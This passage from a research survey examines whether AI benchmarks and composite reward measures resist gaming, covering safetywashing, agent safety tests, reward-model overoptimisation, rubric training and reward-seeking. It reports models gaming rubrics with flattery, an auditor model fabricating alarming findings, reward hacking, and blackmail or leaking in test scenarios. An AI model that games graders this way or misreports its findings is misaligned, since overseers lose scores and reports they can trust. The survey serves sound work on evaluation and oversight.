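None of the work on these indices shows that a composite still measures capability when a developer tries to raise it. The Arena experiment comes closest to testing this, but it concerns a single score. To test an index, researchers would need to train a model to do well on some of the benchmarks, then check whether its overall score rose more than its performance on unrelated tasks.

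Chojecki lists rules meant to make a composite "hard to game", such as changing the layout of websites between tests and requiring at least five tasks in each field. These rules are sensible, but he illustrated the scale with synthetic data and did not test it against a developer trying to beat it. The best experimental evidence for any composite still comes from the phone app in Nairobi, where choosing weights by how hard each behaviour was to fake reduced the errors but did not remove them.

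Epoch's formula suggests how much protection a basket might give. Suppose a model would score 50 percent without drilling on each of ten equally difficult benchmarks, all with a slope of 1, and its developer drills it to 88 percent on one of them. If that benchmark were the only measure, the model's estimated ability would rise by 2 units. With all ten, and their difficulties held fixed, it would rise by only about 0.15. With four benchmarks, the fewest that Ho and colleagues accepted, it would rise by about 0.38. A developer would therefore gain more from drilling when the model has few other results.

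The mismatch would also be visible, since the model would do much better on one benchmark than its overall ability predicted. That would be a useful warning but wouldn't prove gaming. Claude's unusually high coding scores look the same in the data whether Anthropic made the models better programmers or trained them specifically for the test. A coding task that the developer has never seen could help tell the two apart.

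A composite index protects against gaming only if the developer trains for just a few of its benchmarks. Many benchmarks consist of similar questions with short, checkable answers, so a company that trains on large amounts of such material could raise most of its scores together. No single result would then stand out, and the index would rise almost as much as the individual scores.

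## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Epoch's index is meant to measure only capability. People use safety benchmarks to measure other properties, such as whether a model is honest or refuses to help criminals. But a model can often score higher on these benchmarks because it has become more capable, and its developer can then present the capability gain as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this practice "safetywashing" and made the first systematic attempt to find out which benchmarks allow it.

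Suppose an honesty test has 100 questions, and a model scores a point on a question only if it can answer it correctly and does so. An older model can answer 60 of the questions, but on 10 percent of those it tells users what they seem to want to hear instead. A newer model can answer 80, but does this on 20 percent of them. The score rises from 54 to 64, although the newer model is less honest.

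The problem in this example is closer to redundancy, much as economists complained that the Human Development Index largely duplicated national income. Nobody has gamed the test, since companies want more capable models anyway.

### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues needed a single measure of general capability to compare with each safety benchmark. They obtained it in four steps:

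1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they took it as each model's capability score.
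4. They turned every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated its rank correlation with the capability score. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. A safety benchmark that correlates that highly with capability behaves like another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low.

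### Which benchmarks followed capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability. The table gives some examples from across the range.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
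| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by a trick | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

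The correlations with training compute were similar. Among the 21 models whose training compute Ren and colleagues could find or estimate, compute had a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA scores. A company could therefore expect a larger training run to improve its TruthfulQA score, even if it did no work on truthfulness.

ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, while the sycophancy test measures how it behaves. That may be why their correlations with capability have opposite signs, but Ren and colleagues warn against guessing a benchmark's correlation from its description. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, has two versions. One asks questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Its correlation with capability is −0.37. The other includes the answer in the text, so it mainly tests reading comprehension,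 and its correlation is 0.77. The BBQ paper presented the second version only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

More capable models do worse on WMDP, so a company can't use a bigger model to look safer, and Ren and colleagues therefore judged the test unlikely to mislead in this way. But its correlation of −0.88 with capability means that it ranks models in almost exactly the reverse order of capability, which makes it about as redundant as ETHICS. It adds information mainly when a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from an otherwise capable model.

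The 26 models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to produce high correlations. A test could rank tiny models below huge ones, as every capability test does, and still give different scores to two equally capable large models. Sri Lanka and Brazil showed something similar in the Human Development Index. The high correlations are therefore a stronger reason to distrust comparisons between a new model and a much weaker predecessor than comparisons between the new model and a close rival.

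### Two ways to score calibration

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a test measures safety or capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence, the version that Ren and colleagues break down is:

- Brier score = (confidence − share of answers right)² + share right × (1 − share right)

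Only the first part concerns calibration. The second shrinks as a model that is right more than half the time gets more answers right.

Suppose model A is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 for calibration error plus 0.24 for limited accuracy, or 0.24. Model B is always certain but is right only 90 percent of the time. Its score is 0.01 plus 0.09, or 0.10, which is better than model A's even though model B is overconfident.

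Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The calibration part of the score alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues recommend this narrower measure, and they are clearly right for comparing different models. However, it would also give a perfect score to a model that guessed at random among four options and always reported 25 percent confidence.

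### Four tests of agents

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied newer benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model could rely on any one of four safety scores:

- **R-Judge** gives the model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is unsafe.
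- **InjecAgent** and **AgentDojo** test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- **AgentHarm** measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

The tests covered up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge gave usable results for 21 models, InjecAgent for 22, AgentHarm for 19 and AgentDojo for only five. Eighteen models had results on the first three benchmarks, and the table shows four of those models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

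| | R-Judge, share of harmless records passed | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Across all 18, the rank correlation between those two scores was 0.02. It was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The tests measure different behaviour, so weak or negative correlations don't make any of them wrong, but a developer who chose a model by its score on one test could easily have chosen one that did poorly on another.

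Llama-3.1-8B may also score well on AgentHarm partly because it is less capable. AgentHarm scores how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit a crime and fails counts as safe. On a test like this, a model can look less safe after an upgrade just because it has become competent enough to complete the harmful tasks it attempts.

InjecAgent has a related problem, because weaker models often produced output that the scoring program couldn't use. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items, and its score of 0.32 is based only on those answers. The score would be 0.12 if every invalid answer counted as a successful attack and 0.74 if every one counted as safe.

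Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a pattern that wasn't there. Across their first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising danger and refusing to cause it. The correlation disappeared with 18 models. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Anyone who checks a new safety benchmark against capability on a handful of models could make the same mistake.

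### Does knowledge predict safety?

To measure capability, Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardised results on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This composite covers knowledge, not skill with tools. They compared it with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks:

| Outcome | Correlation with knowledge, 20 or 21 models | With 40 or 41 models |
|---|---|---|
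| Completing customer service tasks | 0.60 | not tested |
| Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

A model's knowledge was a much better predictor of whether it could do its job than of whether it behaved safely. The two correlations between knowledge and safety changed considerably when Wang and colleagues added newer models, but chance could explain the changes. Models with about the same knowledge could also behave very differently. For example, on a scale where 1 means never blackmailing or leaking, o3-mini scored 0.99 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

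After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on the jailbreak test. This is reassuring about AgentHarm, but both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, and the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. None of the three widely run benchmarks detectably predicted success at customer service tasks after the same adjustment, but with about 20 models, only a strong relation would have been detectable.

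These results suggest that safety and capability can be separated in principle, even where a particular benchmark mixes them. They also show why the 2024 figures need updating, since Ren and colleagues found that more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well, while results from the larger 2026 panel suggest they resist better. The studies used different jailbreaks and different models, so it is hard to say which explains the change.

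### Always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines two shares: how many of the unsafe records the model catches, and how many of its "unsafe" verdicts are correct. Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that ignored the records and always answered "unsafe" would catch all 301, and 52.7 percent of its verdicts would be correct. Its F1 would be:

- 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

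Five of the 21 models scored less than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini barely beat the constant answer:

| | Always "unsafe" | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records caught | 100% | about 55% |
| Harmless records passed | 0% | 97% |
| F1 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of the first two rows. Giving the same answer for every record always scores 0.50, whichever answer it is. F1 doesn't directly count harmless records that are correctly passed, and the F1 score for a constant answer depends on the share of records that are unsafe. If 80 percent were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.89.

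The flaw matters most if developers start training for the test. A company could raise a poor F1 score by making its model flag every action, which would make the model useless as a monitor. Nothing in Wang and colleagues' work suggests that any company has done this.

Changing the scoring rule solves one problem and leaves another:

| R-Judge scoring rule | Best constant answer | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
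|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.69, by always saying "unsafe" | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50, by either answer | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of harmless records passed | 1.00, by always saying "safe" | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Balanced accuracy keeps a model that always gives the same answer from getting the top score, but it correlates with knowledge almost as strongly as F1 does. The scoring rule that correlates least with knowledge gives a perfect score to a model that always answers "safe". A low correlation with capability is therefore not enough to recommend a test, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

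### Components that cancel out

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied what happens when evaluators average safety tests, which might correct the faults of individual tests. They analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models with a method from human exams. The method uses the same curve as Epoch's older formula, but estimates a difficulty and a slope for each question instead of each benchmark.

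A single underlying ability explained only 47 percent of the differences between models, while three explained 77 percent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues labeled the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

Four of the benchmarks measured strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated with OR-Bench-Hard, at −0.67 and −0.77, because strict models tend to refuse both kinds of request. In a composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the scores therefore partly offset each other, and the average pairwise correlation is −0.18.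 Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing earns points on all three tests, raises the average to 0.78.

Here are four invented models with scores out of 100:

| | Refuses harmful requests, test 1 | Refuses harmful requests, test 2 | Answers harmless requests | Plain average | Average with third test reversed | Average with tests 1 and 2 counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 90 | 20 | 67 | 87 | 55 |
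| Moderate | 75 | 75 | 50 | 67 | 67 | 62.5 |
| Lax | 60 | 60 | 80 | 67 | 47 | 70 |
| Discerning | 90 | 90 | 80 | 87 | 67 | 85 |

The first three models behave very differently, but all have a plain average of 67 because higher scores on one kind of test offset lower scores on the other. Reversing the third test separates them clearly.

The reversed average is a better measure of strictness but a bad measure of how well a model behaves. It ranks the strict model above the discerning one, which refuses just as many harmful requests and is far more useful. When Morris reversed the infant mortality scale in the Physical Quality of Life Index, everyone agreed that fewer deaths were better, but reversing the scale here would give models points for refusing harmless requests.

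The last column shows a second problem. Two of the three tests measure nearly the same thing, so the plain average counts refusal twice. Counting it once breaks the tie in favour of the lax model. The right weighting depends on how much harm an evaluator will accept to avoid a needless refusal.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same difficulty in the full set of eight benchmarks, whose average correlation was only 0.10. Five of the eight mainly reward refusing harmful requests, so a model that refused everything could average about 62 percent even if it scored zero on the other three. As on R-Judge, a constant answer does surprisingly well, and adding more refusal tests to the basket would raise its score.

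The direction in which the parts are scored also affects how accurately a few questions can estimate the whole. Using 25 well-chosen questions, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could reproduce the models' ranking on the strictness composite with a correlation of 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. They advise evaluators to report abilities separately when the benchmarks diverge, and to justify the weights in any average. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise want evaluators to report capability, safe behaviour and company disclosure separately. For refusals, two figures side by side would be far more informative than any of the averages in the table.

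### When safety really does improve with capability

A safety benchmark can be good even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug is safer if the answer is true, whether the developer worked on truthfulness or just trained a bigger model. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, scores on a good test of misconceptions should rise with capability.

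Ren and colleagues accept that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores closely track capability, the property will probably improve as models do. They conclude that safety researchers should work on something else. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, recommends concentrating on problems "that aren't solved with scale".

This advice about where to put effort is sensible, but it depends on the correlation lasting. Safety and capability scores that have risen together from small models to large ones may later diverge, for instance if more capable models become better at telling convincing lies. That is a reason to keep running a benchmark that looks redundant today.

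Progress on one property does not mean that the overall risk has fallen. The models that did better on TruthfulQA also knew more about biological weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares GPT-5 with GPT-2. GPT-5 is better at almost everything, but someone concerned with safety might judge it worse, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

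The dispute is therefore mostly about what a developer may claim. "This model gives fewer false answers" can be true whatever the cause, but "Our safety work made this model more truthful" needs a comparison that holds capability steady, such as one between the same model before and after safety training. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring such comparisons would last, because image recognition researchers proposed measures that controlled for capability and later work gradually moved away from them. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as the narrower calibration measure does.

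Another option is to predict each model's safety score from its capability and report the difference. If models of a certain capability usually score 60 on a safety test and one scores 66, something other than capability must explain the extra six points. Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment with ranks. Reporting the difference works well for research, but if companies competed on it, they would have an incentive to do worse on the capability tests, because a model with a lower capability score would look safer for its ability.

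### Ten recommendations

Ren and colleagues want the correlation with capability reported for every new safety benchmark. They also want developers to recheck old benchmarks as training methods change, and to stop claiming safety improvements based on tests that correlate strongly with capability.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks their designers already knew about, 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and 68 percent used single questions instead of longer conversations. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished serious harms from minor ones, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for the dividing lines.

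Their ten recommendations fall into three groups:

- **Coverage.** Designers should state which risks a benchmark leaves out, search for new kinds of failure, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
- **Risk.** They should take account of how often a situation arises in real use, justify any scale of severity, and report how uncertain the results are.
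- **Measurement.** They should define the harm they are measuring, record exact versions of models and prompts, draw on real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the people it concerns.

None of the ten recommendations includes a check against capability, so a benchmark could meet all of them and still mostly give higher scores to bigger models. The two sets of advice work best together.

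Yu and colleagues illustrate the point about real use with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They multiply the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse by how common such requests were in a collection of real chatbot conversations:

| Kind of request | Refused | Requests per million queries | Not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
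| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The last column follows their formula. Their own table gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't match their other figures and would reverse the order of the two. Either way, how often users get a harmful answer differs by a factor of several hundred, even though the refusal rates look fairly similar.

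But frequency alone would be a poor guide, because one useful answer about making a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of crude jokes. Yu and colleagues therefore want to multiply frequency by severity. They tried this in a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because Yu and colleagues assumed that far more teenagers used ChatGPT. That estimate is useful to a health official deciding which company to call first, but it would be misleading as a safety score for the models, because a company's score could improve just because fewer people used its chatbot.

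## Training a model against several reward measures at once

Experiments that train language models against several reward measures are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a basket resists gaming. Researchers can control how hard a model is trained to raise its score and, in an artificial setup, measure what the score stands for. Outsiders can rarely tell how hard a government or a company has worked to raise a score, and nobody can directly observe the welfare or safety it stands for.

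Developers often train language models using a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's answers. They show people pairs of answers, ask which one they prefer, and train the reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, so too much training against it can make the answers worse, which AI researchers call overoptimisation.

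### One reward model under pressure

Human judgements are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's judgements as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

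They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used a standard statistical distance called KL divergence. If *d* is its square root, the results fit these formulas:

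- Distance in best-of-n sampling: *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*)
- Gold score in best-of-n sampling = *d* × (α − β*d*)
- Gold score in reinforcement learning = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit runs out. This table uses the best-of-n formulas with invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
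|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop at 147. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is a strong test of the formula, though all their models belonged to the GPT-3 family.

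Larger proxies and more preference data both delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy learned almost nothing. The size of the language model hardly mattered. A common safeguard, which penalises a model for moving away from its original answers, worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from them.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier work did not address the practical question of how much optimisation a given set of preference data can support.

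### Why the answers got worse

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. As with exam scores that mix ability and luck, it makes only part of a gain real. If the gold score and the noise are unrelated and follow bell curves, that part is:

- Real share of a gain = variance of gold score ÷ (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

This share is always positive, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in the gold score mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the preference data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

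One remedy is to collect new judgements on the model's latest answers and train a new reward model. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the formula implies that splitting the training into *k* such rounds adds β × *d* × ln *k* to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Retraining the reward model also does not change the damage from random error.

Gao and colleagues' setup has a more basic limit. Their gold model is right by definition, but real people can prefer an answer that only looks good. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand that people trained to grasp a ball learned to look as if it was grasping it. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

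### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a similar experiment with a basket of five reward models, trained on the same data but from different random starting settings. They tried a plain average of the five scores and two cautious rules: using the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the five disagreed.

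In best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimisation, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original answers. The results held even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

The cautious rules work when the reward models make different mistakes. If one of five models scores answers full of technical terms too highly and the other four don't, the mistake doesn't affect the lowest score. If all five make the mistake, the lowest score is also too high.

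The same limit applies to an average. Suppose the error of each reward model has a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average error of *k* reward models then has a variance of:

- 1 ÷ *k* + (1 − 1 ÷ *k*) × ρ

If true quality also has a variance of 1, the formula for the real share of a gain gives:

| Reward models | Correlation between errors | Variance of average error | Real share of a gain |
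|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 63% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 66% |

Combining enough reward models removes nearly all the noise if their errors are unrelated, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five models to a hundred hardly helps.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind. They compared baskets of reward models that had been pretrained separately with baskets whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Both kinds of basket beat a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better, but neither kind stopped reward hacking, which is gaming by a model in training. For example, answers to requests for help increasingly took the form of lists,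 because every reward model in the basket gave lists high scores.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. If that model overrated lists, lists would have counted as good answers and nobody would have noticed the bias. The experiment could therefore show that a basket of reward models corrects chance errors in training, but not that it corrects a bias in people's preferences.

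*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps explain how such habits spread. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait becomes more common if it covaries positively with success. In a toy version, only a hidden quality of each action earned reward. Traits positively correlated with that quality became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, although neither kind affected the reward. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

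When a model is trained on the average of several rewards, a trait's covariance with that average is the average of its covariances with the individual rewards. Training therefore doesn't favor a habit that raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, but a habit that raises every score spreads as fast as it would under a single measure. A useful basket needs measures that score the likely ways of cheating differently, which reward models trained on the same preferences often don't.

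Adding a component to counter one known form of gaming may also fail to help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a correction for response length to the training objective. This changed how well models performed at a given distance from the starting model, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Capping each component

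A different approach is to stop rewarding a component once raising its score further does harm. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) trained a small dialogue model on a composite of two scores. One measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the right purpose, such as asking a question. They judged the results with separate measures of language quality and variety.

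Each component had a point beyond which a higher score went with a worse evaluation. Because the two components were correlated, where that point fell for one depended on the other.

In an invented example, two scores both rise with the length of an answer, and true quality equals *s* − *s*² ÷ 40, where *s* is their sum. A developer who trains on either score alone, with the other at zero, finds that quality peaks at 10 when the score reaches 20. If the developer then caps both scores at 20, their sum can reach 40, where quality is back to zero. The right cap for each is 10, which keeps the sum from passing 20.

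Moskovitz and colleagues therefore looked for the harmful points with both components in place. They then used a form of reinforcement learning that lowers a component's weight during training as it reaches its cap. This gave better evaluation results than fixed weights. UNDP similarly caps income in the Human Development Index, although for a different reason.

A cap on each component limits how much anyone can gain by faking it, and shifts the pressure to components still below their caps. But someone has to know where to set the caps, and Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can for general-purpose AI. Moskovitz and colleagues could set theirs because they had a separate evaluation. If that evaluation had shared the components' faults, they would have set the caps in the wrong places. For a property such as honesty under pressure, developers may have no trustworthy evaluation for setting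 the cap.

### What one missing attribute can cost

All these experiments assume that the basket covers roughly the right things. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved what can happen if it leaves something out. Their theorem concerns a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system that optimises a proxy. It makes these assumptions:

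- The person is always better off with more of any attribute.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The omitted attributes can fall very low.
- Within the limits of the available resources, no gain in some attributes can make up for an endless fall in another.

Under these conditions, continued optimisation of the proxy can push the person's welfare below any given level. Attributes the proxy omits use resources without raising its value, so the system keeps reducing them to free resources for the attributes it includes. Welfare may rise at first, while the gains in included attributes are large and the losses in omitted ones are small. Gao and colleagues note that the resulting curves look very similar to their own.

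The last assumption is the important one. The table compares two ways of valuing ten units of resources divided between a measured attribute *x* and an omitted attribute *y*. With square roots, having none of *y* is worth zero, while with logarithms the loss grows without limit as *y* approaches zero.

| Measured *x* | Omitted *y* | Welfare = √*x* + √*y* | Welfare = ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
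| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

Under the square-root rule, ignoring *y* completely loses less than a third of the possible welfare. Under the logarithmic rule, welfare falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. Even if a proxy covered 99 of 100 attributes, optimizing it would still drive the last one towards zero, and no gain in the other 99 could make up for it.

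The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but real training stops before then. It also assumes that the system optimizes only the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can do better by updating the proxy as they see its effects, or by making the reward also account for the attributes the proxy leaves out, though both remedies require someone to notice what is missing.

Wang and Huang reach a milder result with their version of the multitask model, in which the designer's real aims keep some influence and no quality can fall below zero, so the loss has a limit. They also propose a "distortion index", which compares the weight that guides the agent's behaviour with the weight the designer intended. If λ is the influence of the score, then:

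- Distortion of a measured quality = λ × (reward weight ÷ intended weight) + 1 − λ
- Distortion of an unmeasured quality = 1 − λ

Suppose λ is 0.5, and a reward model gives user satisfaction twice its intended weight and factual accuracy half. The index is 1.5 for satisfaction, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for anything the reward model leaves out. The formula can therefore predict, before the agent is released, that it will flatter its users. Accuracy suffers even though the reward model measures it, so including a component in a basket does not protect it if its weight is too low.

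Wang and Huang also argue that agents with many tools are harder to evaluate, because combining tools creates new ways to go wrong. Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact, and evaluators can check two qualities for each tool. With 20 tools they would cover 40 of 115 qualities, or 35 percent. With 100 tools they would cover 200 of 2,575, or 8 percent.

This argument about coverage is convincing, but Wang and Huang also conclude that hacking must grow without bound, and their proof assumes without support that lower coverage leads to greater distortion. The earlier four-task example suggests this step can fail. When the score and the real aims have equal influence, a bonus on one of the four tasks worth as much as the task itself loses the employer 5.5 percent of the achievable value. With a hundred tasks and the same bonus on one of them, the loss is only 0.5 percent. If that bonus were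 worth as much as all hundred tasks together, the loss would be about 80 percent. The danger comes from concentrating strong rewards on a few measured qualities, not from low coverage alone.

### Rubrics with many criteria

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question, such as mentioning a drug's main side effect or telling the user to see a doctor. Another model checks the answer against each criterion and combines the results into a reward. This reward is a composite index for a single answer, with weights and trade-off rates like other composite indices.

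*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) reported that training on rubrics beat training on a single overall grade by up to 28 percent on part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the comparison shows that this training teaches models to satisfy rubrics written by other people. That is useful, but it can't rule out that the models are gaming both sets of rubrics.

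Models do learn to game rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes a system with more than 10,000 of them. Early in training, the model began opening its answers with compliments on the user's question and praising its own work. The developers added a rubric that detects this behaviour and a veto that cancels all other points if an answer fails a critical criterion. A veto is a good defence against tricks that somebody has already seen. The developers also made each further improvement on a single criterion earn less reward, which is a softer form of cap.

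Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar experience when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They separately tried rewarding the auditor for how concerning its findings were and for whether it found a behaviour planted in the other model's instructions. The auditor learned to game both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

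They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and pick the better one. To keep false alarms rare, they still had to devote part of the training to models with nothing planted in them, and in the best version this was half the training. The resulting auditor, based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never raised a false alarm.

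The innocent models added a measure to the basket that penalises a model for always giving the same answer, as harmless requests do in a test of refusals. This measure helped because it counteracted the reward for finding misbehaviour, whereas a second reward for finding misbehaviour would have encouraged the same false alarms as the first.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model trained on many measures can learn a separate trick for each. It can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the task. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

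Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. The method had three steps:

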